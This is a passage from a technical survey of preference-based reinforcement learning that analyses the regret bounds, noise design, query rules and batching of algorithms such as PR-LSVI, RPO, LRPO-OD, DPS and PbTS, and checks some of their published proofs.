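The algorithm chooses π_{k−1} before it draws the current noise, so φ(π*) − φ(π_{k−1}) is a fixed vector given the past. The noise in that direction is therefore normally distributed and has a constant probability of being large enough.

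Replaying π_{k−1} also limits regret. Each policy's loss counts once when the policy is new and once when the agent replays it, so the total is about twice the regret of the new policies. A fixed comparison policy would lose the same amount in every round, so regret would grow in proportion to K unless that policy were optimal. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues instead drew both trajectories from the current policy. Wu and Sun object that as the policy becomes more deterministic, the two trajectories become nearly identical and the agent learns little from comparing them.

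### Noise on values or a transition bonus

Efroni and colleagues' UCBVI-TS and Cassel and colleagues' RE-LSVI add noise only to the rewards and use a bonus for the transitions, whereas PR-LSVI uses noise for both. Its value noise comes from randomised least-squares value iteration, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016 for agents that observe every reward.

In the earlier example, an action leads to a valuable state half the time but has failed on its first three tries. A bonus raises the action's estimated value by a fixed amount until the agent has tried it more often. Value noise raises the estimate in some rounds and lowers it in others, so the agent tries the action again only when a draw is high enough.

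This makes optimism rarer. The reward noise offsets the reward error with probability at least 16%, and the same holds for the value noise and the transition error. The two draws are independent, so both noises offset their errors with probability at least 2.5%. This probability is enough for the proof, but it multiplies the bound by about 40. Comparing the sum of the errors with the sum of the noises would raise the guaranteed probability to about 8%. With a transition bonus, as in UCBVI-TS, only the reward noise has to offset its error.

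Value noise also has to be wide. The transition errors at the H steps might all be in the same direction and add up directly, while independent noise partly cancels, so Wu and Sun make the noise √H times wider than the error bound at a single step. The length of each noise vector adds another factor of about √d. By this accounting, replacing the noise with a bonus that covered the same errors would reduce the leading term of the regret by a factor of √(dH), or about 14 for 20 features and 10 steps.

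The reward noise is necessary for tractability here, as it is with total scores. The value noise seems more like a design choice, since a transition bonus would also work with dynamic programming.

### Truncating instead of clipping

Value noise can produce absurd estimates for a state-action pair that the agent has rarely seen, and the errors could grow as the agent works backwards.

As with RE-LSVI, clipping every value to its possible range would create a bias. Suppose a state's estimated value is 9, the possible range is 0 to 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. Clipping lowers 37% of the draws to 10 and raises almost none to 0, so the average falls from 9 to about 8.2. The bias is largest for the best states, where optimism matters most, and it can build up over the steps. Clipping also makes the total noise along a trajectory non-normal, so the 16% argument no longer applies.

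PR-LSVI uses the width of φ(s, a), measured with Σ_h, rather than the noisy value to decide when to truncate. When the width is below a cutoff, the agent uses the noisy estimate unchanged, and when it is above twice that cutoff, the agent uses H − h. In between, it blends the two, which keeps the value function continuous, as the proof requires. The widths depend only on past data, so the agent knows which pairs it will truncate before it draws any noise, and the remaining noise is still normally distributed. Truncation also can't make the agent pessimistic about the future, since no policy can earn more than H − h in the remaining steps.

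The cutoffs are so low that the transition error at an untruncated pair is at most 1, so errors grow at most linearly with the number of steps. But they also make the agent treat nearly everything as unknown at first. It can visit truncated pairs on the order of d⁶H⁴γ² times, where γ = √(κ + B²) measures how hard the reward is to estimate from comparisons.

Truncation also removes an advantage that noise has in REPO, where the noise keeps the set of possible policies simple. In PR-LSVI, the value function depends on the matrix Σ_h through the truncation rule. The proof has to account for all d² entries of that matrix, which makes the error bound for the value regression larger by a factor of about √d.

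### When to ask

Let θ₀ and θ₁ be two independent draws of the reward parameter from the distribution in step 2. The agent asks for a comparison if

E|x·(θ₀ − θ₁)| > ε.

Wu and Sun suggest estimating this average by drawing many pairs of reward models, but it has an exact formula. Both draws have mean θ̂, which cancels in the difference. Each contributes a variance of σ²w(x)², so x·(θ₀ − θ₁) is normal with mean zero and standard deviation √2·σ·w(x). The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Therefore

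E|x·(θ₀ − θ₁)| = (2/√π)·σ·w(x) ≈ 1.13·σ·w(x), with w(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

The agent can compute this directly from Σ⁻¹, without drawing any reward models.

In the toy problem with σ = 1 and ε = 0.2, if the agent keeps comparing left twice with right twice, the width after n answers is √(8/(1 + 8n)), or roughly 1/√n. The agent stops asking after 32 answers. With ε = 0.1 it stops after 128, so halving the threshold quadruples the number of questions.

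A weakness of the rule is that it ignores how predictable the answer is, because θ̂ cancels out of the formula. If one trajectory is better by 10 units of reward, a person following the logistic model picks it 99.995% of the time, so the agent learns almost nothing from the answer. When the width is large, the agent still asks, and it gives the answer the same weight in Σ as any other. A rule based on disagreement about the probability of the answer, rather than about the reward, would skip many such questions.

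### The trade-off between regret and questions

With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to logarithmic factors, PR-LSVI guarantees

regret ≤ εK√d + d³H^(5/2)·γ√K + d^(17/2)·H^(11/2)·γ³,

number of questions ≤ d⁴γ⁴/ε².

The first term of the regret comes from rounds in which the agent makes no query, where σ·w(x) is at most 0.89ε. The noise vector is longer than σ by a factor of about √d, so the reward error can add about ε√d to the regret in each of these rounds. The second term comes mainly from the value noise, since the reward noise contributes only about d^(3/2)·γ√K when d is at least H. The third term comes from the truncated visits and grows with K only through logarithmic factors.

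If ε = K^(−b) for some b between 0 and ½, then, ignoring factors other than K, regret is of order K^(1−b) and the number of questions is of order K^(2b). Over a million rounds, b = ½ gives regret of order 1,000 with a question in every round, while b = ¼ gives regret of order 32,000 with on the order of 1,000 questions. The agent has to know K in advance to set ε this way. With a fixed ε, the regret bound eventually grows in proportion to K.

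Wu and Sun call this trade-off near-optimal because of a lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 for contextual dueling bandits, which are single-step comparison problems. Any algorithm that guarantees regret of order K^(1−b) must ask on the order of K^(2b) questions on some problem. This is because telling apart two options whose rewards differ by Δ = K^(−b) takes about 1/Δ² = K^(2b) answers. An agent that asks far fewer can't reliably pick the better option, so it loses about Δ in a constant fraction of rounds, for a total loss of order K·Δ = K^(1−b).

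The match concerns only the dependence on K. Wu and Sun say that the dependence on d and H may be loose. The closed form shows that the bound on questions certainly is. Whenever the agent asks, w(x)² is greater than πε²/(4σ²). By the elliptical potential lemma, the squared widths of the questions, each capped at 1, sum to at most 2d·log(1 + 4K). For small ε, this gives

number of questions ≤ (8/π)·(dσ²/ε²)·log(1 + 4K).

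Since σ is of order γ√d, this is of order d²γ²/ε², which is smaller than the published bound by a factor of d²γ². The published bound has the extra factor because its proof first rescales the disagreement by its largest possible value.

For a tabular problem with 10 states, 2 actions and a horizon of 10, d is 20. Scaling the features down to length 1 makes B as large as H√d ≈ 45, and γ is then about 155. With ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the published bound is about 9 × 10¹³ questions and the tighter one is about 10 million.

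The regret bound is weaker still. Regret can't exceed 2H = 20 per round, and because of the bound's third term, the bound improves on that trivial limit only after about 7 × 10²¹ rounds.

The prescribed noise has the same problem. For 100,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the formula in the proof gives a σ of about 36,000. Even if the agent compared the same two trajectories in every round, the noise on their difference would have a standard deviation of about 115 at the end, although the true difference is at most 10. With ε = 1, the agent would ask in all of those rounds. The query rule could save questions in practice only with much less noise, but then the theorem would no longer apply.

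### The curvature constant and the scale of rewards

Most of γ in this example comes from the curvature constant κ. The difference between two total rewards lies between −H and H, so for the logistic link

κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H).

For H = 10 this is about 22,000. For H = 20 it is about 485 million.

The published bounds depend on √κ through γ, but the proof doesn't fully support this. One step converts an error in the predicted answers into an error in the reward. A reward error of Δ changes the probability of an answer by at least Δ/κ, so the squared change is at least Δ²/κ², but the proof uses Δ²/κ. Correcting this step replaces κ with κ² in γ, which raises γ from about 155 to 22,000 for H = 10. Wu and Sun's other algorithm, a Bayesian method called PbTS, has a full factor of κ in its regret bound.

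The correction is probably unnecessary for the logistic link. As with ratings, the information in an answer is Δ² times the slope, which is at least Δ²/κ. The proof measures the change in probability with total variation distance, which ignores the variance of the answer. Hellinger distance accounts for this variance and should restore √κ.

Wu and Sun also mention scaling total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, where the logistic link has a κ of only about 5. This wouldn't help if scaling only meant changing the units, for example by dividing all rewards by 10. People would give the same answers as before, so the link function in the new units would be ten times steeper, with a κ of about 2,200. Reward differences would be ten times smaller, which would offset the steeper link and leave them just as hard to detect.

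The value κ ≈ 5 holds only if people follow the unscaled logistic curve when totals differ by at most 1. They would then choose the best possible trajectory over the worst only 73% of the time, which may not be true for a task where good and bad behaviour are easy to tell apart. With a linear link, (1 + x)/2, the best trajectory can win every time and κ = 2. This link requires each extra unit of reward to raise the chance of winning by the same amount, however large the difference already is.

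The exponential factor may not be necessary for comparisons. In the problems that Du and colleagues used to prove it unavoidable for thumbs-up ratings, all trajectories have nearly the same total reward, so a comparison of any two falls near the middle of the sigmoid, where answers are most informative. As PR-LSVI improves, π_k and π_{k−1} should also earn similar rewards, so most of its comparisons should fall there too. But PR-LSVI, like SegBiTS, sets its noise as if every answer came from the flattest part of the curve.

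## Using any planner and choosing comparisons in batches

PR-LSVI has a built-in planner and assumes transitions that are linear in known features. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) removes both restrictions by leaving the planning to a separate solver. Its algorithm, RPO (Randomized Preference Optimization), handles only the reward. An extended version collects many pairs of trajectories, then selects the most informative ones for comparison.

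### RPO step by step

Rewards are still linear in d known features, but states and actions may be continuous, and RPO assumes nothing about the form of the transitions. Episodes have no fixed length. Instead, a reward h steps ahead counts with weight g^h for some discount g below 1, so 1/(1 − g) plays the role of the horizon. The feature vector φ(τ) is the discounted sum of the features along the trajectory. In each round the agent does the following:

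1. It fits θ̂ to the past answers as PR-LSVI does, allowing parameters of length at most B.
2. It draws θ̃ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance β²Σ⁻¹, where Σ is λI plus the sum of xxᵀ over past comparisons.
3. It gives θ̃ to the solver, which returns a policy π_k.
4. It plays π_k and the previous policy π_{k−1} once each and asks which trajectory is better.

### What the solver must deliver

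Given any reward parameter θ, ε > 0 and δ > 0, the solver must run in polynomial time and return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value under θ is within ε of the best possible. Such solvers are called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). RPO sets ε = 1/√K, so the planning errors add up to about √K over K rounds.

The agent doesn't have to know the transitions, because the solver can learn them by interacting with the environment. Solvers that meet the assumption exist for tabular problems and linear MDPs. For other environments, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues suggest methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which gradually improves a neural network policy by trial and error. PPO works well in practice but isn't guaranteed to meet the assumption in general, so the theorems apply to general decision processes only when a solver that meets it is available.

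The assumption also means that the regret covers only the two policies the agent plays in each round and omits the many episodes the solver uses for its own learning. A solver that learns by trial and error typically needs on the order of 1/ε² = K episodes per call, or K² over the whole run. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but with a real car these episodes would make up most of the driving. A reward-free method, which explores the environment once and can then plan for any reward, would avoid repeating this learning, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that practical solvers are usually not of this type.

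### Regret relative to a reference policy

As with PR-LSVI, the proof measures everything relative to the previous policy, because comparisons don't reveal the overall level of reward. Let

A(θ) = max over π of θ·(φ(π) − φ(π_{k−1}))

be the largest advantage over π_{k−1} that any policy has under the reward θ. Then

V(π*) − V(π_k) ≤ [A(θ*) − A(θ̃)] + (θ̃ − θ*)·(φ(π_k) − φ(π_{k−1})) + ε.

PR-LSVI's version also had to account for errors in the estimated transitions. Here the solver's guarantee reduces them to ε.

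The bracket is at most zero when the draw is optimistic. A(θ) is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex, and over the confidence ellipsoid it is largest somewhere on the boundary. A linear function touches A at that point and lies below it everywhere else. If the noise goes at least as far in that direction as the boundary, A(θ̃) is therefore at least as large as the maximum over the whole ellipsoid. The boundary is one standard deviation from the centre, so this happens in about 16% of draws. (The proof uses a lower bound of 8.6%.)

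For the other draws, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues follow Abeille and Lazaric instead of using an independent copy of the noise. They compare an optimistic draw with the worst parameter in a wider ellipsoid that contains nearly all draws. The difference is at most about β√d times the width of φ(π_k) − φ(π_{k−1}), up to logarithmic factors. Comparing the two policies shrinks this width, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the losses.

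With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over K rounds is at most of order

√κ·d^(3/2)·√K,

up to logarithms and factors for the horizon and the size of the rewards and features. Regret here is the average shortfall of the two policies in each round.

The factor √κ comes from the confidence radius β. With high probability, the log-likelihood of the true θ* is lower than that of θ̂ by at most about d·log K, a bound that does not involve κ. Each comparison adds curvature of at least 1/κ in the direction x, so the squared distance between θ* and θ̂, measured with Σ, is at most of order κd·log K. β is the square root of this bound. Because the argument works directly with the likelihood, it avoids the step that made the √κ factor doubtful for PR-LSVI. But κ can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

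Schlaginhaufen and colleagues present the bound as an improvement on PR-LSVI's d³√(κK). Much of the difference probably arises because PR-LSVI's bound accounts for learning the transitions, while RPO leaves that to the solver.

### A guarantee for the final policy

Low regret doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good. RPO has a pure exploration version for users who care only about the final policy. This version draws θ̃ from a normal distribution centered at zero instead of at θ̂. After K rounds, the agent averages all its estimates θ̂ and uses the solver to find a policy for that average. With high probability, this policy is within order √(κd³/K) of the best, up to logarithmic factors. Getting within ε of the best therefore takes on the order of κd³/ε² comparisons.

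The mean-zero draws replace Pacchiano and colleagues' intractable search for the two policies whose difference has the largest width. In RPO, the solver picks the policy that gains most from the noise relative to the previous policy, and the noise is largest where the difference between policies has a large width. With at least constant probability, the pair the agent plays has a width within a factor of about √d of the largest possible in a comparison with the previous policy.

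The agent can perform very poorly while it learns. In the toy problem, it would go left twice or right twice with equal probability forever, whatever answers it received, so its regret would grow in proportion to K.

The low-regret version also gives a guarantee of the same order, but only for a policy picked at random from all those it has played. On average, such a policy falls short of the best by R(K)/K, where R(K) is the total regret. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can have both low regret and a guarantee for a single final policy.

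*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) had already shown how to solve many preference problems with existing algorithms for ordinary rewards. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, that method needs on the order of κ²d³/ε² comparisons, a factor of κ more than RPO, which is a big difference when κ is in the thousands.

### Collecting pairs first and asking later

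RPO has to stop after every round, wait for an answer and refit the reward. The extended version, LRPO-OD ("lazy" RPO with optimal design), works in batches:

1. The agent keeps θ̂ and Σ fixed. In each round it draws a new θ̃, gets a policy from the solver, and plays it and a fixed reference policy once each. It stores the two trajectories without asking for a comparison.
2. It tracks what the determinant of Σ would be if Σ included every stored pair. When this exceeds (1 + C)·det Σ, the batch ends.
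3. It chooses which stored pairs to ask about and collects all the answers.
4. It adds those comparisons to Σ, refits θ̂, and asks the solver for the best policy under θ̂ itself. This becomes the reference policy for the next batch.

UCBVI-TS uses the same determinant test to avoid recomputing a matrix root. The test works before any answers arrive because Σ depends only on the trajectories.

The reference policy accounts for half of the regret, so the proof must also bound its loss. Its shortfall relative to π_k is

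V(π_k) − V(π_ref) = (θ* − θ̂)·(φ(π_k) − φ(π_ref)) + θ̂·(φ(π_k) − φ(π_ref)).

The last term is at most ε, because π_ref is nearly the best policy under θ̂. The other term is at most β times the width of φ(π_k) − φ(π_ref), so the reference policy can be much worse than π_k only while the agent is uncertain about how the two compare. The regret bound grows by a factor of √(1 + C) and a constant.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

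To choose the pairs, LRPO-OD uses D-optimal design, which maximises

log det(Σ + sum of xxᵀ over the chosen comparisons).

This makes the region of plausible rewards as small as possible. (The E-optimal design in E-LinUCB maximises the smallest eigenvalue instead.)

Finding the best set of comparisons is a hard combinatorial problem, so the agent chooses them one at a time. Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + w(x)², where w is the width as before. The agent therefore picks the pair with the largest width, updates the matrix and repeats. A new comparison adds less to the log-determinant as the agent chooses more of them, and for functions with this property the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. As with PR-LSVI's query rule, the choice doesn't depend on how predictable an answer is.

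Suppose drives have two features, smoothness and speed, and past comparisons have made Σ = diag(10, 2). The agent's estimate of the value of smoothness is therefore more certain than its estimate for speed. The agent can request a comparison for pair A, whose drives differ by (3, 0), or pair B, whose drives differ by (1, 2).

| | Pair A, (3, 0) | Pair B, (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared width | 9/10 = 0.9 | 1/10 + 4/2 = 2.1 |
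| Determinant after asking (now 20) | 38 | 62 |
| Squared width once B is in Σ | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The agent asks about B first, even though the drives in A differ more, because B reveals more about speed. After that, asking about A is more informative than asking about B again.

The agent stops asking as soon as the determinant reaches the value it would have if the agent had asked about every stored pair once. With C = 9, for example, it might store nine pairs like A before a pair like B ends the batch. Asking about all ten would bring the determinant to 548. The greedy method asks about B, A, B, A, B, A and B, which brings the determinant to 674 after only seven questions.

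But the agent has asked about B four times. Early stopping always depends on such repeats, because the determinant stays below the target if the agent leaves out any pair without repeating another. The theory assumes that repeated answers are independent, but a person who sees the same two drives four times will probably give the same answer each time. Asking four different people would come closer to meeting that assumption.

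### What batching saves

Take d = 20, C = 1, 100,000 rounds, and feature differences no longer than √λ. The number of batches is then at most

d/log(1 + C) · log(1 + K/d) = 28.9 · 8.52 ≈ 246.

The proof assumes that the greedy choice does at least as well as asking about every pair. If it achieved only the guaranteed 63%, the limit would be about 390. The agent refits the reward and waits for people a few hundred times instead of 100,000 times. A batch contains about 400 pairs on average, and several people can label them at the same time.

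The theory does not guarantee this saving in labels. Sekhari and colleagues proved a lower bound under which any algorithm with regret of order √K must request on the order of K labels on some problems. LRPO-OD requests fewer only when the stored pairs are redundant enough.

Batching doesn't reduce planning either, since the agent still calls the solver in every round. It could make the calls within a batch in parallel, though, because all the draws in that batch come from the same distribution.

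*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses experimental design to choose a set of exploration policies that will generate informative comparisons, whereas LRPO-OD uses it to choose among trajectories the agent has already collected.

### Balancing a pole with 150 comparisons

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on Isaac-Cartpole-v0, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They compared RPO, the batched version with and without optimal design, and PPO trained on the true reward. A program generated the preferences from the same reward. Each run had 30 rounds with five comparisons per round, so RPO used at most 150 comparisons. In each round, PPO ran for 30 training steps as the solver.

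Over ten runs, all three preference-based algorithms performed about as well as PPO with the true reward. LRPO-OD reached the highest reward and needed significantly fewer comparisons than the others. In the pure exploration version, the algorithms performed poorly during training, as expected, but their final policies were again competitive, and LRPO-OD again needed the fewest comparisons.

PPO with the true reward used about 4.9 million reward observations, which appears to correspond to 50 training steps of about 98,000 observations each. At that rate, the 900 PPO steps in an RPO run would simulate about 88 million steps of the environment. RPO needs fewer human answers but much more simulation, which is worthwhile here because a run took less than three minutes on one computer.

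The experiment provides little evidence about the noise itself. The noise scale β stayed between about 1 and 3.4, but for δ = 0.05 the theorem requires at least 4.7 even with a single feature and the smallest possible κ, and more in any realistic case. The experiment also did not include a version without noise, so a greedy agent might have done just as well on this task. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple control tasks with synthetic feedback.

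### Updating the reward without refitting

Even with batches, every refit uses all past answers, because the logistic likelihood can't be reduced to running sums. With total scores, least squares needs only two such sums, Σ and the sum of yφ. According to *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a sufficiently accurate refit after k answers takes on the order of k·log k gradient evaluations. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models.) Refitting after each of 100,000 answers would take about 55 billion evaluations, while refitting after each of 246 batches would take at most about 280 million.

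Li and colleagues' method uses each answer once and then discards it. It keeps only the current estimate θ̂ and a matrix M, which starts at λI and records the curvature of the past log-likelihood. After a comparison x with answer y, the agent computes

M̃ = M + η·sigmoid′(x·θ̂)·xxᵀ,

θ̂_new = θ̂ − η·(sigmoid(x·θ̂) − y)·M̃⁻¹x,

where η is a step size. If θ̂_new is longer than B, the agent moves it to the nearest allowed point, with distance measured by M̃. It then adds sigmoid′(x·θ̂_new)·xxᵀ to M.

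With one feature, θ̂ = 0, M = 4, η = 1, x = 2 and y = 1, this gives M̃ = 5 and θ̂_new = 0.5 · 2/5 = 0.2. The method approximates the new answer's log-likelihood with a quadratic. The exact log-likelihood would give 0.2005, so the approximation makes almost no difference here.

The time and memory the one-pass method needs for an update don't depend on the number of past answers. Its error bound, measured with Σ, is of order √(κd) up to logarithmic factors. This is the same order as RPO's radius, so in theory the method loses little statistical accuracy.

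Li and colleagues prove this for contextual bandits, where each round has a single step. The agent sees a prompt, chooses two responses and learns which one a person prefers. The first response has the highest estimated reward, and the second has the highest sum of estimated reward and uncertainty about how its reward differs from the first's. This optimistic rule is easy to compute when the agent can score each response separately, and its regret over T rounds is of order d√(κT), without the extra factor of √d from sampling. In a multi-step problem, the optimistic search would be intractable again. RPO's proof mainly requires an ellipsoid that contains θ*, so the one-pass estimate could probably replace the refit in RPO, though neither paper proves this.

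Li and colleagues tested their method on reward models that used 4,096 features from the last layer of either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each method could use 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses, selected either at random or actively. The table gives training time and accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama time | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time |
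|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random | 69.5% | 4,876 s | 67.4% | 4,653 s |
| Maximum likelihood, active | 69.8% | 4,982 s | 67.3% | 4,701 s |
| One-pass, random | 69.0% | 1,456 s | 66.8% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass, active | 70.4% | 1,489 s | 67.1% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass method took less than a third of the time with similar accuracy. These runs used a practical variant that approximates the matrix and sets the regularisation differently. With B = 1 and features of length at most 1, the theorem's λ would be about 1.1 million. At that value, 6,400 answers could move the estimate by at most about 0.03.

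Active selection made less difference. It raised the one-pass method's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on Llama, but changed the other three results by at most about 0.3 points, which is within the reported variation of about half a point. Computing widths required too much computation at this scale, so the agent instead generated several responses to a prompt and asked about those with the highest and lowest predicted reward. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test choosing comparisons by width. The two selected responses may differ mostly in ways that the reward model already captures, in which case the answer would do little to improve it.

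## General and neural reward models: sampling from a posterior

Every algorithm so far relies on rewards that are linear in known features, so the matrix Σ can set the size and shape of the noise. No single matrix can do this for a neural network or another nonlinear reward function, because what we can infer from an answer about other trajectories depends on which reward function is true.

The agent can instead draw a whole reward function from the posterior, which gives each candidate r a weight of

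prior(r) × (product over past answers of the probability of that answer under r).

The agent then plans for the reward function it has drawn. In the toy problem, suppose only three reward functions are possible: left earns 1 and right 0, right earns 1 and left 0, or both earn ½. If all three start out equally likely and a person prefers going left twice to going right twice, their probabilities become 59%, 8% and 33%. After three such answers, the probabilities are 84%, 0.2% and 15%. With a neural network, the agent can't list every candidate this way because the weights have too many possible settings.

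### Dueling Posterior Sampling

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gave the first regret guarantee for learning from comparisons of trajectories. Its algorithm, DPS, keeps one posterior for the transitions and one for the rewards. In each round, it draws a transition model and a reward function and plans a policy for them, then repeats this with fresh draws to get a second policy. It runs each policy once, receives a preference between the two trajectories, and updates the posteriors.

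The transition posterior is simple because the agent sees every transition. For each state-action pair, the agent starts with a small pseudo-count for every possible next state and adds the transitions it observes. For example, an action might lead to a valuable state half the time but fail on its first three tries. With pseudo-counts of 1 for success and 1 for failure, the sampled success rate is still above one half in about 6% of draws, so the agent will eventually try the action again without needing an exploration bonus.

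DPS can use any reward model that yields a posterior. The version with a guarantee assumes a linear link, where the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is ½ plus the difference in their rewards. It fits the reward parameters θ̂ by least squares and draws from a normal distribution with covariance β²Σ⁻¹, as RPO does.

The proof couldn't follow the usual route for linear bandits. There, every action that costs the agent reward also adds its own feature vector to Σ. With comparisons, the agent loses reward on both trajectories but learns only about their difference. (PR-LSVI and RPO later got around this by measuring values relative to the previous policy.) Novoseller and colleagues instead bound the information ratio,

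(expected loss)² / (information gained about which policy is best).

If this ratio is never above Γ, the losses over K comparisons add up to at most √(Γ·K·I), where I is the total information that can be gained. There are at most A^(SH) deterministic policies, so I is at most SH·log A. When the agent knows the transitions and draws one of its two policies from a fixed distribution, Γ is at most SA/2. The total expected loss of the other policy is then at most S√(AHK·log A/2).

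With unknown transitions and two changing policies, the theorem gives only an asymptotic rate of S√(2AT·log A) over T steps. It applies once the sampled transitions have converged to the true ones, and it doesn't bound how long that takes or how much the agent loses in the meantime. Novoseller and colleagues expect the agent to learn the transitions much faster than the rewards. This seems reasonable because the agent observes every transition but gets only one bit about the rewards per round.

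The information-ratio argument also relies on the agent choosing each policy with exactly its posterior probability of being the best. The algorithm samples from a normal distribution widened by β, which isn't the exact posterior for yes-or-no answers, so the theorem doesn't describe the algorithm exactly.

In simulations, DPS came close to an agent that saw every reward. The tests used RiverSwim (a chain of six states in which a small, easily found reward distracts from a larger one), random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, and Mountain Car, with 100 runs each. DPS often did best with Gaussian processes, which model similar state-action pairs as having similar rewards, but the Gaussian process versions have no complete regret analysis. In RiverSwim, most versions did better with slightly noisy answers than with nearly noiseless ones, because the noise helped the agent stop settling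 for the small reward.

### PbTS: sampling both rewards and transitions

Wu and Sun proved a bound that holds from the first round and for nonlinear models. Their algorithm, PbTS (Preference-based Thompson Sampling), starts with priors over transition models and reward functions. In each round it samples a transition model and a reward function from the current posteriors, computes the optimal policy for them, and plays that policy and the previous round's policy. It uses PR-LSVI's rule for deciding when to ask for a comparison, but applies it to reward functions drawn from the posterior.

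Because the draws come from the exact posterior, the best value in the sampled model equals, on average, the best value in the real one, and the proof doesn't need optimism or widened noise. The agent chose the previous policy before making the current draw, so that policy's value also has the same average under the sampled and true rewards, and subtracting it doesn't change the expected loss. This loss reduces to two prediction errors, one about transitions and one about the difference in reward between the two policies.

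Wu and Sun bound the reward error by considering the set of all reward functions that predict the past answers about as well as the best-fitting one. With high probability, this set contains both the true reward function and the sampled one, so their predictions for past comparisons are nearly the same. Their predictions for the next comparison can still differ, and the bound depends on how often that can happen.

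### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension counts how many times functions that agree on all past inputs can still disagree on a new one. Russo and Van Roy introduced it in 2013. The definition starts with dependence between inputs. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if every two functions f and f′ in the class with

sum over i of |f(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ)|^p ≤ ε^p

also satisfy |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, no input is ε′-dependent on the ones before it. The version with p = 1 is never larger than the more common version with p = 2.

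Suppose a driver can take 100 routes, exactly one of which is worth 1 while the others are worth 0. There are only 100 possible reward functions, but the eluder dimension is 99 for any ε below 1, because a driver who has tried only routes worth 0 can't tell whether the next is worth 0 or 1 until only one route is left. If each route's reward is instead linear in two known features, such as length and traffic, the rewards of two sufficiently different routes determine all the others. The dimension is then about 2, up to a logarithmic factor, however many routes there are.

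Neural networks can behave like the 100 routes. A single ReLU neuron outputs max(0, w·x − ½) for an input x and weights w, here both of length 1. The output is zero unless x lies within 60 degrees of w. The number of directions that are all more than 60 degrees apart grows exponentially with the dimension of x, and any of them could be the one with a reward. The eluder dimension of even this small class therefore grows exponentially too, and the bound is of little use for networks in general.

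For PbTS, the relevant inputs are pairs of trajectories, and the functions are differences in reward, since comparisons reveal nothing else. Write D_R for the eluder dimension of this class and D_P for that of the transition models, both with p = 1 and ε = 1/K. Also let L_R and L_P be the logarithms of their bracketing numbers. A bracketing number counts how many pairs of lower and upper limits it takes to enclose every function in the class closely. The Bayesian regret over K rounds is then at most of order

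εK + H²·D_P·√(K·L_P) + κ·D_R·√(K·L_R),

up to logarithms, where ε is now the threshold for asking. For linear rewards with d features, D_R and L_R are both about d, so the last term is κd^(3/2)√K. RPO has the same dependence on d and K but only √κ, and its bound is worst-case.

The number of questions is at most of order κ²·L_R·D/ε², where D is the eluder dimension with p = 2 at scale ε/2. (An alternative bound uses p = 1 but also grows with √K.) The trade-off between regret and questions is therefore the same as for PR-LSVI.

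All of this assumes that the agent can draw exactly from the posterior. Wu and Sun say that the posterior is the computational bottleneck and that the usual substitute is bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to randomly reweighted data. PbTS would also work for rewards that depend on the whole history, if the agent could plan for them.

### Sampling a value function

An agent can also sample the values of actions directly. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, put the posterior on functions f_h(s, a), each a guess at the total reward from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. After drawing f, the agent needs no further planning because it can take the action with the highest value in each state. As in PbTS, the agent also plays the previous policy and asks which trajectory is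 better.

Comparisons depend on rewards, not values, so the posterior has to convert one into the other:

r(s, a) = f_h(s, a) − E[max over a′ of f_(h+1)(s′, a′)].

If going left has a total value of 1.5 and the best continuation is worth 1, the reward for going left is 0.5. The continuation's value is an expectation over the next state s′, so computing it takes a transition model, although Feng and Fu call their method model-free. They assume for simplicity that the agent knows the transitions, and suggest estimating them from counts in practice. They say the estimation adds only lower-order terms to the regret. But counts are accurate everywhere only if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair, which isn't guaranteed, and in a large problem it visits most states at most once.

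The structural assumptions concern the Bellman error, which is the gap between f_h and the value that the true reward and f_(h+1) imply for step h. The Bellman eluder dimension D_B is the eluder dimension of these errors, averaged over the state-action pairs that a policy visits. The class of functions must contain the true values, and applying the equation above with the true reward must never lead out of it. Because the agent works with distributions over functions, Feng and Fu first enlarge the class to include every posterior that could arise. With high probability, the regret is then at most of order

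κH√(D_B·K·L),

where L is the logarithm of the bracketing number of the enlarged class, plus a term for the failure probability.

Linear classes stay linear when enlarged, so D_B and L are both about d, and the bound is κHd√K. For a finite class, the bound can be much worse. Over K rounds, there are 2^K possible sequences of answers and potentially as many posteriors, so L can grow in proportion to K. The bound then also grows in proportion to K and guarantees nothing. Feng and Fu acknowledge this and leave open which other classes avoid the problem.

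Feng and Fu also give κ = 2 for the logistic link, but its slope is never above ¼, so κ is at least 4, and far larger for long horizons. They don't show that sampling is tractable either. They call the posterior the bottleneck and note that approximate samplers have performed about as well in other work, but without guarantees.

### PSPL: old comparisons from an unreliable rater

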